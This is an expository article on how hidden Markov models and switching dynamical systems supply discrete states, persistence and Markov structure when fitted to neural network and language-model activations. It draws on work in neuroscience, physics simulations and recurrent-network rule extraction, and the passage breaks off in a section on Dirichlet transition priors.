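# Discrete states and Markov structure supplied by the readout model when it is fitted to neural network activations

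## Reading hidden states out of network activations

Hidden Markov models and switching dynamical systems are statistical models for sequences. Both assume that each time step has one of a small number of unseen labels, and fitting them to a recording means working out which label goes with which step. Engineers have long used them to segment speech, and biologists to segment DNA. Neuroscientists fit them to the firing of groups of neurons. The hidden Markov model is now probably the most common tool for finding sequences of states in such data, according to the review *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022). More recently, researchers have fitted the same models to the internal activity of AI language models and reported regimes, phases or "latent policies" of reasoning.

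These models always return discrete states, even when fitted to something that varies continuously, such as the height of a river. So when a study reports phases, some of what it reports may come from the network and some from the statistical model used to interpret its activations, called the readout model or decoder.

### From activations to a time series

An artificial neural network computes by passing lists of numbers from layer to layer, and the numbers that a given input produces are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token gets a vector of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for the running version of this vector: the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so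 far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and a small network computes the feed-forward term from each token's vector separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

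A passage of text therefore produces a grid of vectors, one for each layer and each token. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) keeps the whole grid and indexes it by generation step and layer. To get an ordinary time series, a researcher fixes one layer and takes its vector at every token or at wider intervals. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, keep only the final-layer vector that follows each sentence boundary, while Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, keep the vector at the last token of each sentence, at one chosen layer. Carson and Reisizadeh found that changes from token to token were mostly small and noisy, while changes from sentence to sentence were orders of magnitude larger, so how sharply a series appears to jump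 depends partly on how often it is sampled.

A transformer computes each token's vector from that token's own embedding and from information about earlier tokens that it gets through attention. It has no rule that turns a layer's vector at one token into the same layer's vector at the next. An equation that treats token position as time and moves the series from step $t$ to step $t+1$ is therefore a summary chosen by the analyst. It may be an excellent summary, but we shouldn't expect the weights to implement it.

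### The two models

In a hidden Markov model (HMM) the unseen state $s_t$ takes one of $K$ values, and two rules govern the sequence:

$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i)=T_{ij}, \qquad y_t \mid (s_t=i) \sim p_i(y).$$

The transition matrix $T$ holds the probability of moving from each state to every other, and its diagonal holds the probabilities of staying in the same state. The distribution $p_i$ describes the observations $y_t$ during state $i$. For activation vectors, $p_i$ is commonly a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance.

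*Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* (Bechhoefer, 2015) describes a protein in water that flips between a folded and an unfolded shape. Experimenters cannot see the shape directly, so they fix one end of the protein to a surface, attach a bead to the other, and measure the light the bead scatters, which dims as the bead rises. The shape is $s_t$ and the brightness is $y_t$. The shapes form a Markov chain, meaning that the next shape depends only on the current one. The brightness readings need not form a Markov chain, because a single noisy reading leaves doubt about the shape and earlier readings can reduce that doubt.

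A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) adds a continuous state $x_t$ between the discrete state and the data. The discrete state follows a Markov chain as before, and selects which linear rule moves $x_t$ forward. In the formulation of Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, with the observation rule shared across states,

$$x_{t+1}=A_{s_{t+1}}x_t+b_{s_{t+1}}+v_t, \qquad y_t=Cx_t+d+w_t,$$

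where $v_t$ and $w_t$ are Gaussian noise. A value of the discrete state in such a model is a regime.

Although both are called states, an HMM state is roughly a region where observations cluster, while an SLDS regime is a rule for how the system moves. A lift passing the fifth floor is at the same height whether it is going up or down, so an HMM fitted to its height would have one state there, while an SLDS could have two regimes, one for each direction.

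If the researcher observes $x_t$ directly, the second equation is unnecessary and the model becomes an autoregressive HMM, which Linderman and colleagues treat as a special case of the SLDS. Both language-model studies above describe their model as a switching dynamical system, but they use essentially this simpler form, since they apply the regime equations to vectors already computed from the activations. In the standard version of either model, the probability of switching regimes does not depend on the continuous state.

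### Fitting and decoding

Fitting the model is circular because estimating $T$ and the $p_i$ by counting and averaging requires the states, while inferring the states by routine probability calculations requires the parameters. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets round this by alternating between the two. It starts from guessed parameters, computes how probable each state is at each step, re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the fit stops improving. EM may reach only a local maximum of the likelihood, as *Bayesian hidden Markov model analysis of single-molecule force spectroscopy* (2011) notes, so different starting guesses can produce different sets of states.

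The forward-backward algorithm computes the state probabilities that EM needs. Its forward pass goes through the series in order, predicting the next state from $T$ and then correcting the prediction with the new observation. This gives the filtered posterior, $P(s_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_t)$, which is the probability of each state given the data so far. The backward pass adds the later observations and gives the smoothed posterior, $P(s_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_N)$, where $N$ is the length of the series.

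Numbers make the difference plainer. Bechhoefer uses a toy HMM with two states, plus and minus, which switches with probability 0.2 at each step and whose readings are wrong 30% of the time. Suppose the readings show a long run of plus, one minus, and another long run of plus. How probable is it that the true state was plus at the odd step? (What follows is worked from his equations.)

- From the minus reading alone, the answer is 30%.
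- The filter arrives at that step about 85% confident in plus, which Bechhoefer gives as its ceiling in this model. Allowing for a switch, it predicts plus with probability 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71. The minus reading multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, so they become (0.71/0.29) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.05, or 51%.
- The smoother gets the same support again from the later run. The odds become (0.71/0.29)² × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 2.6, or 72%.

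The minus reading, which differed from the others, has disappeared from the decoded sequence. Removing it is right in the toy model, because the states persist and the instrument is unreliable. But the arithmetic would be the same if the minus were genuine and the assumed switching probability of 0.2 were wrong.

Smoothing also affects timing. The filtered estimate lags behind a change, whereas the smoothed estimate, as Bechhoefer notes, starts to change before a sudden jump. This is harmless when describing a finished recording, but it is a serious problem in a test of prediction, because the smoothed estimate at step 10 already uses data from step 11.

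To label time steps with states, the analyst can take the most probable state at each step separately or use the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most probable path through the whole sequence. *A gentle tutorial on accelerated parameter and confidence interval estimation* (2022) gives the formulas for both. The two methods can give different answers, and the step-by-step method can even produce a transition that $T$ does not allow. Neuroscientists often add further conditions. Brinkman and colleagues describe a common practice of labelling a time bin only when the posterior for some state exceeds 0.8, and a newer one of keeping only states that stay above 80% for at least 50 consecutive milliseconds. The second rule is meant to limit overfitting, but it also excludes very brief states from the results, even if they occurred in the neural activity.

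Researchers usually also choose the number of states $K$, and many take the value with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that decreases as the fit improves and increases with the number of parameters.

### What a report of phases claims

A phase is an unbroken run of time steps decoded as the same state. People who say that a network "moves through phases" are usually making three claims. First, the activity is discrete, meaning that it occupies a few distinct configurations and spends little time between them. Second, the states persist, so each step tends to have the same state as the one before. Third, the state sequence is Markov, meaning that once the current state is known, earlier states don't help predict the next one. Harrasse and colleagues, for instance, hypothesise a discrete state that persists over time and model its switching as a Markov chain.

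These are separate properties, and a series can have any one of them without the other two.

A system can have discrete states without being a first-order Markov chain. For example, a lamp might show red or green, each half the time. On odd-numbered steps it usually repeats the colour of the previous odd step, and on even-numbered steps the colour of the previous even step, with no connection between the two series. Neighbouring steps then match only half the time, as they would by chance, so the colour at each step can be predicted from the colour two steps earlier but not from the colour one step earlier.

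Hourly outdoor air temperature is persistent without having discrete states or being Markov. Each reading is close to the last, but the temperature varies continuously instead of moving between separate levels. The series is not Markov because the next reading depends on more than the current one. A reading of 15 degrees tends to be followed by a warmer one on a spring morning and a cooler one in the evening.

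A process can have the Markov property without having discrete states. For example, if each value is −0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise, only the current value helps to predict the next. The values are continuous and tend to change sign at every step.

An AR(1) process is a continuous series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. With a coefficient of +0.9, the series is both Markov and persistent but has no discrete states, so long decoded phases may not indicate discrete states.

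The usual measure of persistence, $p_{\text{stay}}$, is the fraction of steps at which the state does not change. It means little without a baseline, because uneven use of the states can produce a high value on its own. If a sequence uses one state 90% of the time and another 10%, shuffling its steps still gives a $p_{\text{stay}}$ of about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Discreteness is partly a matter of degree. Bechhoefer pictures the protein as a ball in a landscape with two wells. The ball's position is continuous, and calling everything left of the ridge "unfolded" and everything right of it "folded" works only if the ball stays in each well for much longer than it takes to move around within it. Brinkman and colleagues observe that discrete states can approximately describe continuous trajectories, and vice versa, so the choice between them depends in practice on the structure of the data and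 the amount of noise. Even so, there may still be a fact worth finding out about whether the activity lingers in a few places and crosses quickly between them, or drifts.

Fitting an HMM to network activations does not settle whether the network itself has discrete states with Markov transitions, because the model assumes both. A plain HMM does not assume that states persist, since the fit can put small numbers on the diagonal of the transition matrix $T$. But almost any slowly changing series will make those numbers large.

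### Decoder-supplied structure

To test whether a feature of the decoded states is decoder-supplied structure, a researcher can run the same pipeline on data known to lack that feature, either built for the purpose or found. The feature is decoder-supplied if the pipeline produces it from these data too. The researcher chooses a statistic for the feature, such as $p_{\text{stay}}$ for long phases, and compares its value on the original data with its value on the data that lack the feature. The whole pipeline has to be rerun unchanged, including the compression of the activation vectors, any smoothing, the choice of $K$, the priors and the decoding rule, since any of these may be the source of the feature.

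Suppose a pipeline gives a $p_{\text{stay}}$ of 0.80 on a network's activations and 0.79 on artificial data with no states. Then the 0.80 is not evidence that the network has states, nor is it evidence against them, because the network may have states that this pipeline is unable to detect. If the artificial data had given 0.55, discrete states would be one possible explanation for the difference.

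Neuroscientists have tested whether the sharp transitions found by HMMs are real. An HMM fit tends to show activity staying in one state and then jumping to another, and the jump could reasonably be attributed to the model. Brinkman and colleagues report that in several cortical studies the transitions took about a tenth as long as the states lasted. They were also significantly faster than those the same analysis found in shuffled recordings or in artificial data whose states changed gradually. The comparison with the gradual data is more informative, because those data contain states and lack only the abrupt transitions. Based on such work, La Camera, Fontanini and Mazzucato (2019), in *Cortical computations via metastable activity*, conclude that the sharp transitions are not an artefact of the HMM. That seems fair for those recordings, but the result concerns only the sharpness of transitions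 in particular data, and using the same software on another network is not enough to extend it to that network.

### Why use these models at all

Researchers fit discrete-state Markov models to network activations partly to compress them. The model reduces a series of vectors with thousands of entries to a string of labels and a small table of transition probabilities, which a person can inspect. It also segments each trial separately, without needing the boundaries marked in advance. La Camera and colleagues stress the importance of single-trial analysis for brain recordings, because states change at different moments in different trials and averaging across trials would blur most of the findings they review.

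Some systems really do switch between discrete states. Proteins fold and unfold, and ion channels open and close. In simulated networks of spiking neurons with strongly connected clusters, theory predicts several configurations in which the activity can linger, and an HMM fitted to the simulated spikes correctly divides them into discrete states.

The true answer is less certain in living brains, so researchers check whether the states predict something outside the fit. La Camera and colleagues describe recordings from area V4, part of the visual cortex, in monkeys doing an attention task. An HMM split the activity into vigorous "ON" and faint "OFF" periods, and the animals were more likely to notice a change in the stimulus during an ON period. The labels therefore carry information about behaviour, but this does not establish that there are two states, because a continuously varying level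 of excitability, divided at a threshold, could give the same result.

The discrete states of an HMM can be useful even when they represent a continuous quantity, such as position. In one example from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in navigation, HMM states corresponded to positions along a track. This was true even when the model was fitted only to brief bursts of activity that occurred while the animal was not exploring the track, which made up about 2% of the session.

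## Discrete states fitted to continuous processes

The HMM states in the hippocampus example divided a continuous track into stretches. A model with more states could have divided it into shorter stretches, because a track has no natural number of parts.

Any continuous quantity can produce the same result. The number of states $K$ is chosen before the fit, and the algorithm adjusts $K$ distributions to describe the data together as well as it can. It cannot return "no states" as an answer. Similarly, a histogram set to ten bins divides the data into ten bins whether or not there are gaps at the bin edges. An HMM fit can leave a state almost unused, but an extra state usually improves the fit because several narrow distributions describe the readings more precisely than one wide one.

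A good fit is therefore weak evidence for discrete states. If a quantity is spread evenly over a range, and we divide the range into $K$ equal bins and replace each reading with the midpoint of its bin, the mean squared error is $1/K^2$ of the original variance. Two bins account for 75% of the variance and five account for 96%, even though the data contain no clusters.

Unlike a histogram, an HMM uses the order of the readings, so brief crossings of the border between two states tend to disappear from the decoded labels, as the stray minus reading did in Bechhoefer's toy model. The labels therefore look steadier than histogram bins would, even if the underlying quantity is only drifting.

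### The sign of an AR(1) process

An AR(1) process shows how much persistence a partition can produce on its own. Scale the process so that its variance is 1:

$$x_{t+1}=\varphi x_t+\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varphi$ is the coefficient and $\varepsilon_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. Label each step plus or minus according to the sign of $x_t$. How often do neighbouring steps have the same label?

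Treat $x_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point in a plane. They are independent standard Gaussians, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The current label depends on which side of the vertical axis the point lies. The next label depends on which side of a second line it lies, the line where $\varphi x_t+\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\,\varepsilon_t=0$. The two lines cross at the origin at an angle of $\arccos\varphi$, and the labels differ only if the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges between them. Those wedges take up $2\arccos\varphi$ of the full $2\pi$, so

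$$p_{\text{stay}}=1-\frac{\arccos\varphi}{\pi}.$$

The average phase lasts $1/(1-p_{\text{stay}})$ steps, which gives these values:

| $\varphi$ | $p_{\text{stay}}$ | Average phase, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 9.9 |

A report that a network "stays in the same state 90% of the time" is compatible with a process that has no discrete states. The two labels even account for $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance. Shuffling the steps would lower $p_{\text{stay}}$ to 0.50, but this shows only that neighbouring values are similar.

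The value of $p_{\text{stay}}$ also depends on the sampling interval. Keeping only every fifth value of the process with $\varphi=0.95$ reduces the correlation between neighbours to $0.95^5\approx0.77$ and lowers $p_{\text{stay}}$ from 0.90 to 0.78. In language models, persistence measured from token to token is therefore not comparable with persistence measured from sentence to sentence.

The formula can also serve as a rough baseline for persistence. Suppose a noise-free signal switches between two levels, +1 and −1, and stays put with probability 0.9. The correlation between its neighbouring values is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An AR(1) process with that correlation would have a $p_{\text{stay}}$ of 0.80, so the signal persists more than its correlation alone predicts, though noise in the readings narrows the gap. The formula covers one Gaussian quantity cut at its mean, so for many dimensions or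 more than two states a researcher would have to simulate the baseline.

### Simulated particles in one well and two

Fitting an HMM is less crude than labelling by sign, so it might do better. In *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025) fitted HMMs to simulated particles whose motion they knew to be continuous.

Each particle moves along a line under two influences: a force that pushes it towards lower energy and random kicks from the surrounding heat. The standard description of such motion is the overdamped Langevin equation. In small time steps $\Delta t$ it becomes

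$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\frac{\Delta t}{\zeta}f(x_n)+\text{noise},$$

where $\zeta$ is the friction and $f$ is the force, equal to minus the slope of the energy curve $U(x)$. The noise is Gaussian with variance $2\Delta t\,kT/\zeta$, where $kT$ is the typical thermal energy. A simulated instrument then reads the position, with or without an error of its own.

If the energy curve has a single parabolic dip, or well, the force is $-\kappa x$ for some stiffness $\kappa$, and the update becomes $x_{n+1}=(1-\kappa\Delta t/\zeta)x_n+\text{noise}$. This is an AR(1) process, so the sign example above describes a particle in one parabolic well. Bechhoefer pictures his protein in a landscape with two wells separated by a barrier. A physicist would expect one state for the single well and two for the double well.

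For the single well, Schweiger and colleagues simulated frequent sampling with no instrument error and fitted four models to the resulting path:

- An HMM with two states returned a clean path that jumped between two levels.
- An HMM with three states added a short-lived state that looked like an intermediate between the others.
- When BIC chose the number of states, it settled on three, and the decoded path was essentially identical to that of the three-state model.
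- A Bayesian nonparametric HMM, which infers the number of states along with everything else, also filled in the smooth motion with intermediate states.

None of these states corresponds to a well, because there is only one well and every fit divided it. The agreement between the methods is weak evidence that the states are real. Once BIC has selected three states, the BIC-chosen model is a three-state HMM, so those two results could hardly have differed. The nonparametric model is a more independent check, but it too assumes that the particle occupies discrete states.

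The double well result is perhaps more surprising, because an HMM seems to be the right kind of model for it. With a barrier of about $2kT$, a reading every microsecond and no instrument error, Schweiger and colleagues found that five states, the most complex model they tried, had the best BIC. They attribute the extra states to the smooth passage between the wells. An HMM treats readings within a state as independent draws from one distribution, but a particle stays close to where it was a microsecond earlier. Dividing the range into narrower bands lets the transition matrix capture some of this dependence. The fit improves at every step, so over a long recording the total improvement can outweigh BIC's penalty for extra parameters.

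Schweiger and colleagues kept the energy curve the same and made the data worse in two ways. In some runs they averaged the readings over longer and longer windows, which is called binning, and in others they added more and more instrument noise. In both cases BIC eventually selected the expected two states, because the averaging or the noise had hidden the motion over the barrier.

They also changed the barrier while keeping the clean sampling. When the barrier was high and the wells were narrow, the two-state HMM followed the signal closely. With a lower barrier, the particle crossed more often, and the nonparametric model gave a different number of states and a different path from the other two. Widening a high barrier, so that each crossing took longer, produced similar disagreements. When the barrier was both wide and low, the BIC and nonparametric fits had four states. A discrete description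 seems to work best when crossings are rare and quick and the wells give clearly different readings.

Schweiger and colleagues knew the correct number of states because they had built the wells. A researcher without that knowledge could keep binning the data until the count looked sensible or, in their words, "bin our way down to the desired state number". Binning also discards time resolution, and they know of no theoretical justification for adding noise to existing data. They conclude that unless independent experiments constrain the analysis, an HMM applied to a physical system gives the answer its user wanted before collecting the data. That seems too strong for the high, narrow barrier, where two states described the motion well. It is fair for the single well, where the number of states depended on the fitting procedure and none of the results was correct.

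They propose changes to the model instead:

- **Continuous time.** A hidden Markov jump process lets transitions happen between measurements, after waiting times drawn from an exponential distribution. This helps with fast switching between narrow wells, but the model still assumes discrete states, so Schweiger and colleagues say that it doesn't fix the main problem.
- **Continuous space.** The analyst can drop the states and infer the energy curve $U(x)$ itself, using a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth curves) as the prior. The number of wells is then something to read off the inferred curve. The method becomes much harder when a detector averages over an exposure, since infinitely many paths can produce the same average.
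- **A calibrated noise model.** The analyst measures how the instrument errs, so that the model can separate a change in the reading from a change in the system. Schweiger and colleagues consider this essential whether the states are discrete or continuous.

Schweiger and colleagues give the equations for these alternatives but do not apply them to the wells. They use individual simulated paths to show that the failure can happen, but do not estimate how often each method fails.

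Neural network activations resemble the clean condition in which BIC chose five states, because researchers can read them directly from a computer's memory, with almost no instrument error and no detector to calibrate. The "noise" in a model of activations mostly stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as the content of the text. The models in the two language-model studies, by Carson and Reisizadeh and by Harrasse and colleagues, include rules for how each vector depends on the last. They therefore don't assume that readings within a state are independent, so this cause of extra states should be weaker. But they can still divide one smoothly curving rule into several linear pieces, each labelled a regime.

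### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

Researchers encountered the same problem more than thirty years ago in artificial recurrent networks, which keep a vector of activations and update it by a fixed rule with each new input.

Many of these networks learned formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. A finite-state machine can recognise that language. It has a fixed list of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. To find out whether a trained network had learned such a machine, researchers recorded its activation vectors, grouped them into clusters, treated each cluster as a state and tabulated the transitions. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*,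 found that in networks with the minimum number of hidden units the activation patterns came to match the nodes of the grammar, but that a network could also recognise the grammar perfectly without this match.

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that extracting finite-state machines by clustering a network's activation vectors can produce machines that the network does not implement. He starts from the automata-theory definition of a state, under which two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead groups vectors that are currently close. If those vectors later diverge, the cluster is not a state in the sense that a finite-state machine requires.

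In some systems, nearby points separate exponentially fast, which is called sensitivity to initial conditions. Kolen built a small recurrent network with three units and no varying input. Its output was A when the first unit was below zero and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01, all of which gave output A. The points first straddled the border between A and B at the seventh step. By the seventeenth they were spreading over a sheet, and by the fiftieth they covered the whole region in which the network moves. An observer who knew only that the network started in this cluster would see it lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B, with no input to account for the difference. The extracted machine's transitions would seem random, although the network follows a fixed rule. Smaller clusters would delay the separation but not prevent it.

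One of Kolen's simpler examples starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping any whole part. The number is labelled A if it is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3. For example, 0.1 becomes 0.2, so A can lead to A, and 0.3 becomes 0.6, so A can also lead to B. Doubling stretches the interval for A over the intervals for A and B, the interval for B over those for C and A, and the interval for C over those for B and C. If the starting number is random, each of the two possible transitions from a label has probability one half, and the labels form an exact first-order Markov chain with three states. A transition matrix fitted to the labels would be statistically correct, but it would reveal little about the mechanism, because the rule involves no chance after the start and the number is never confined to three values.

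Kolen's other argument doesn't depend on chaos. It uses a white dot on a bicycle wheel that turns at a steady speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one. If the wheel turns 10 degrees between looks, each run has 18 letters and $p_{\text{stay}}$ is 17/18, or 0.94. The dot moves the same 10 degrees between looks whether or not the letter changes.

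Kolen used the wheel to argue that computational complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions. He collected the runs from many wheels turning at different speeds and treated each pair of runs as a sentence. With two regions, the resulting language requires matching the number of l's to the number of r's, however large that number is. No finite-state machine can do this, but a context-free grammar, which is more powerful, can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, three counts have to match, and even a context-free grammar is not enough, although the wheels are the same.

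The argument depends on pooling wheels of many speeds. With two regions, a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, which a finite-state machine can handle. So the example doesn't show that one system's record can belong to an arbitrary complexity class. For state models, it is enough that the number of states and how long each lasts can depend on where the observer draws the boundaries between regions.

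Kolen did allow one use for extraction, in which an engineer trains a network only to obtain a finite-state machine and then throws the network away. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the network worked like the machine. Kolen's objection applies to claims about how the network computes.

### When a network does form states

Kolen showed that extraction can fail, but some trained networks do have discrete states. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its activation space to match the states of the smallest deterministic machine for that computation. The proof applies to networks that compute reliably despite some noise, such as rounding errors.

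In this organisation, as the textbook account *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* describes it, each state of the machine has its own region of activation space. The regions can't overlap, because any two states of the smallest machine give different outputs for some future string, and a single point can't produce both. When a given symbol arrives, every point in a region must move into the region for the machine's next state. Points may spread out inside a region, but they can't split between two regions on the same input, which rules out the false randomness in Kolen's three-unit example.

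Casey's theorem assumes that the network reliably performs a finite-state computation. It provides no way to tell whether a particular network does so, and correct answers on a finite set of strings do not establish it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out to answer Kolen with experiments. They trained recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages of 0s and 1s often used as a benchmark, and clustered the activations to extract finite-state machines. Extraction was stable even across networks trained from different random initial activations. But retraining from random starts does not test for the sensitivity Kolen described, in which nearby points inside one trained network may separate as it runs.

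Wang and colleagues also kept only the most frequent transition for each state and input symbol, so the extracted machines were deterministic partly by construction. Some machines classified long strings better than the networks they came from. This is useful for engineering, but it also means that those machines did not reproduce the networks' behaviour exactly.

They identify one way that using too few clusters can produce false randomness. Suppose two real states lead to different next states on the same input. If the number of clusters, $K$, is too small, one cluster may contain both states, and it will appear to lead sometimes to one next state and sometimes to the other. So irregular transitions alone don't show whether a network has no discrete states or has more than the model allows.

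Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, developed a test that separates activation vectors by their future outputs, as the definition of a state requires, rather than by visible clusters. Their networks had two hidden units, so every activation vector is a point in a square. The test first divides the reachable points into those the network would accept and those it would reject. It then splits each group according to which group its points move to after a 0 and after a 1, and repeats. If every group eventually leads to just one group on each symbol, the procedure stops and the resulting machine matches the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, meaning that no finite-state machine recognises it, then in theory the splitting never ends.

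A computer has to approximate the square with a grid, and on a finite grid the splitting always stops. Blair and Pollack therefore ran the procedure on a coarse grid and a finer one and compared the sizes of the largest machines. A similar size on both suggests a regular language, while rapid growth suggests that there is no finite machine to find. They trained one network on each of Tomita's seven sets of strings:

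| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in Tomita's smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| N3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| N4, on learning its strings | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| N4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| N5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| N6, on learning its strings | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| N6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

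Five of the seven networks appeared not to be using a finite-state machine when they first learned their training strings. N4 and N6 developed one with more training, but N2, N3 and N7 still had none after 10,000 passes through the data. Clustering with $K = 5$ would have returned a machine with at most five states for any of them.

For N4, the finer grid gave a machine with up to 2,564 states after 371 passes and one with four states a pass later, although the weights had moved by only 0.004. Almost identical weights can therefore produce either kind of behaviour, and which kind a network has cannot be inferred from good performance on the training strings.

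N5 shows the opposite risk. The finer grid gave a machine with seven states, but N5's reachable points form no obvious clusters, so an analyst looking for clusters might have concluded that it had no states. The coarse grid gave 21 states, which shows that poor resolution can add states as well as hide them.

Blair and Pollack describe their results as strong empirical evidence, not proof, and they do not claim that the method is efficient in higher dimensions. The method also needs the network's own rule for moving from one vector to the next, which a single transformer layer does not have. The comparison across resolutions is easier to apply to language models. An analyst can at least check whether the number of states found in the activations stabilizes as the sampling becomes finer, which it did not do in Schweiger and colleagues' double well.

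Even when clusters are real, the network may not have learned them. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why clusters can appear before training. Researchers commonly start recurrent networks with small random weights, and each update then shrinks the distance between any two activation vectors that receive the same input. If each update multiplies that distance by at most $C$, where $C<1$, two histories that end in the same $n$ symbols give vectors at most $C^n\sqrt{N}$ apart, where $N$ is the number of units and each activation lies between 0 and 1. With 16 units and $C=0.5$, five shared symbols bring the vectors within 0.125 of each other, in a space whose opposite corners are 4 apart.

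The clusters in such a network correspond to the last few symbols it read. They help predict the next symbol, and a model built from them behaves much like a Markov model of the text. A researcher could correctly report the clusters as internal states of the network but wrongly attribute them to training. For this reason, Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing a trained network with models extracted from the same kind of network before training.

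## Transition priors, phase length and the Markov assumption

Clusters can supply the states, but how long a decoded path stays in each state also depends on the transition matrix. The calculation that removed the stray minus reading in Bechhoefer's toy model also shows how long a real change of state must last before a decoder is likely to report it.

### The cost of a brief visit

Suppose an HMM has two states, plus and minus. Readings are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of +0.5 in plus and −0.5 in minus. Both states have the same self-transition probability $a$, which is the probability of staying for another step. Suppose the system is in plus, moves to minus for $L$ steps and then returns. The Viterbi algorithm includes this visit in its path only if that makes the whole path more probable than staying in plus throughout.

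The readings count in favour of the visit. For a single reading $y$, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\ln\frac{p_-(y)}{p_+(y)}=\tfrac12(y-0.5)^2-\tfrac12(y+0.5)^2=-y.$$

During the visit $y$ averages −0.5, so each step adds 0.5 nats of evidence on average. (A nat is the unit of evidence in natural logarithms, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

The transition matrix counts against it. Over the same stretch, the constant path has $L+1$ factors of $a$, while the path with the visit has $L-1$ factors of $a$ and two of $1-a$. The visit therefore costs

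$$2\ln\frac{a}{1-a}\ \text{nats},$$

however long it lasts. Dividing the cost by 0.5 gives the number of steps at which an average visit breaks even. In the last column, the true phases follow the same matrix that the decoder uses.

| $a$ | Average true phase, in steps | Cost of a visit, in nats | Steps needed | True phases shorter than this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.8 | 6 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.4 | 9 | 57% |
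| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 | 19 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 28 | 3% |

So even with the right matrix, a decoder at $a=0.9$ will miss many of the true phases. Each miss joins the phases on either side, so the decoded phases are longer than the true ones. A wrong matrix can make this much worse. If the true phases average 10 steps but the decoder uses $a=0.99$, 85% of them are shorter than the 19 steps needed for detection.

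The limit is not a sharp one, because readings vary. The evidence from $L$ steps has mean $0.5L$ and variance $L$. At $a=0.9$, about half of all 9-step visits have enough evidence to outweigh the cost, as do 12% of 4-step visits and 86% of 18-step visits. (These figures hold the visit's boundaries at their true positions. Viterbi can shift them, which helps a little.)

The limit also depends on the number of states and how far apart they are. With ten states, $a=0.9$ and nine equally likely destinations, each switch has a probability of only 0.011. A visit and return therefore lowers the path's log prior probability by 8.8 nats, and the visit has to last about 18 steps to offset this. If the state means differ by $d$ standard deviations, each step adds $d^2/2$ nats of evidence on average. At $d=3$, a single step adds 4.5 nats, enough to offset the penalty for a visit in the two-state model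 at $a=0.9$.

Evidence from independent dimensions adds up, so states fitted to activation vectors with hundreds of entries may be far enough apart that the transition matrix has almost no effect on the decoded path. If the vectors are first compressed to a few dimensions, the matrix may have a large effect. A researcher can check this by decoding the series again with all transitions equally probable, so that each label depends only on its own reading. If the phases become much shorter, the original matrix was responsible for part of their length.

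### Two kinds of Dirichlet prior

Many researchers also put a prior on the matrix itself. The usual choice for each row is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. In EM, it works by adding imaginary transitions, called pseudo-counts, to the transitions estimated from the data. If $n_{ij}$ is the estimated number of transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the pseudo-count, then

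$$T_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}+c_{ij}}{\sum_k (n_{ik}+c_{ik})}.$$

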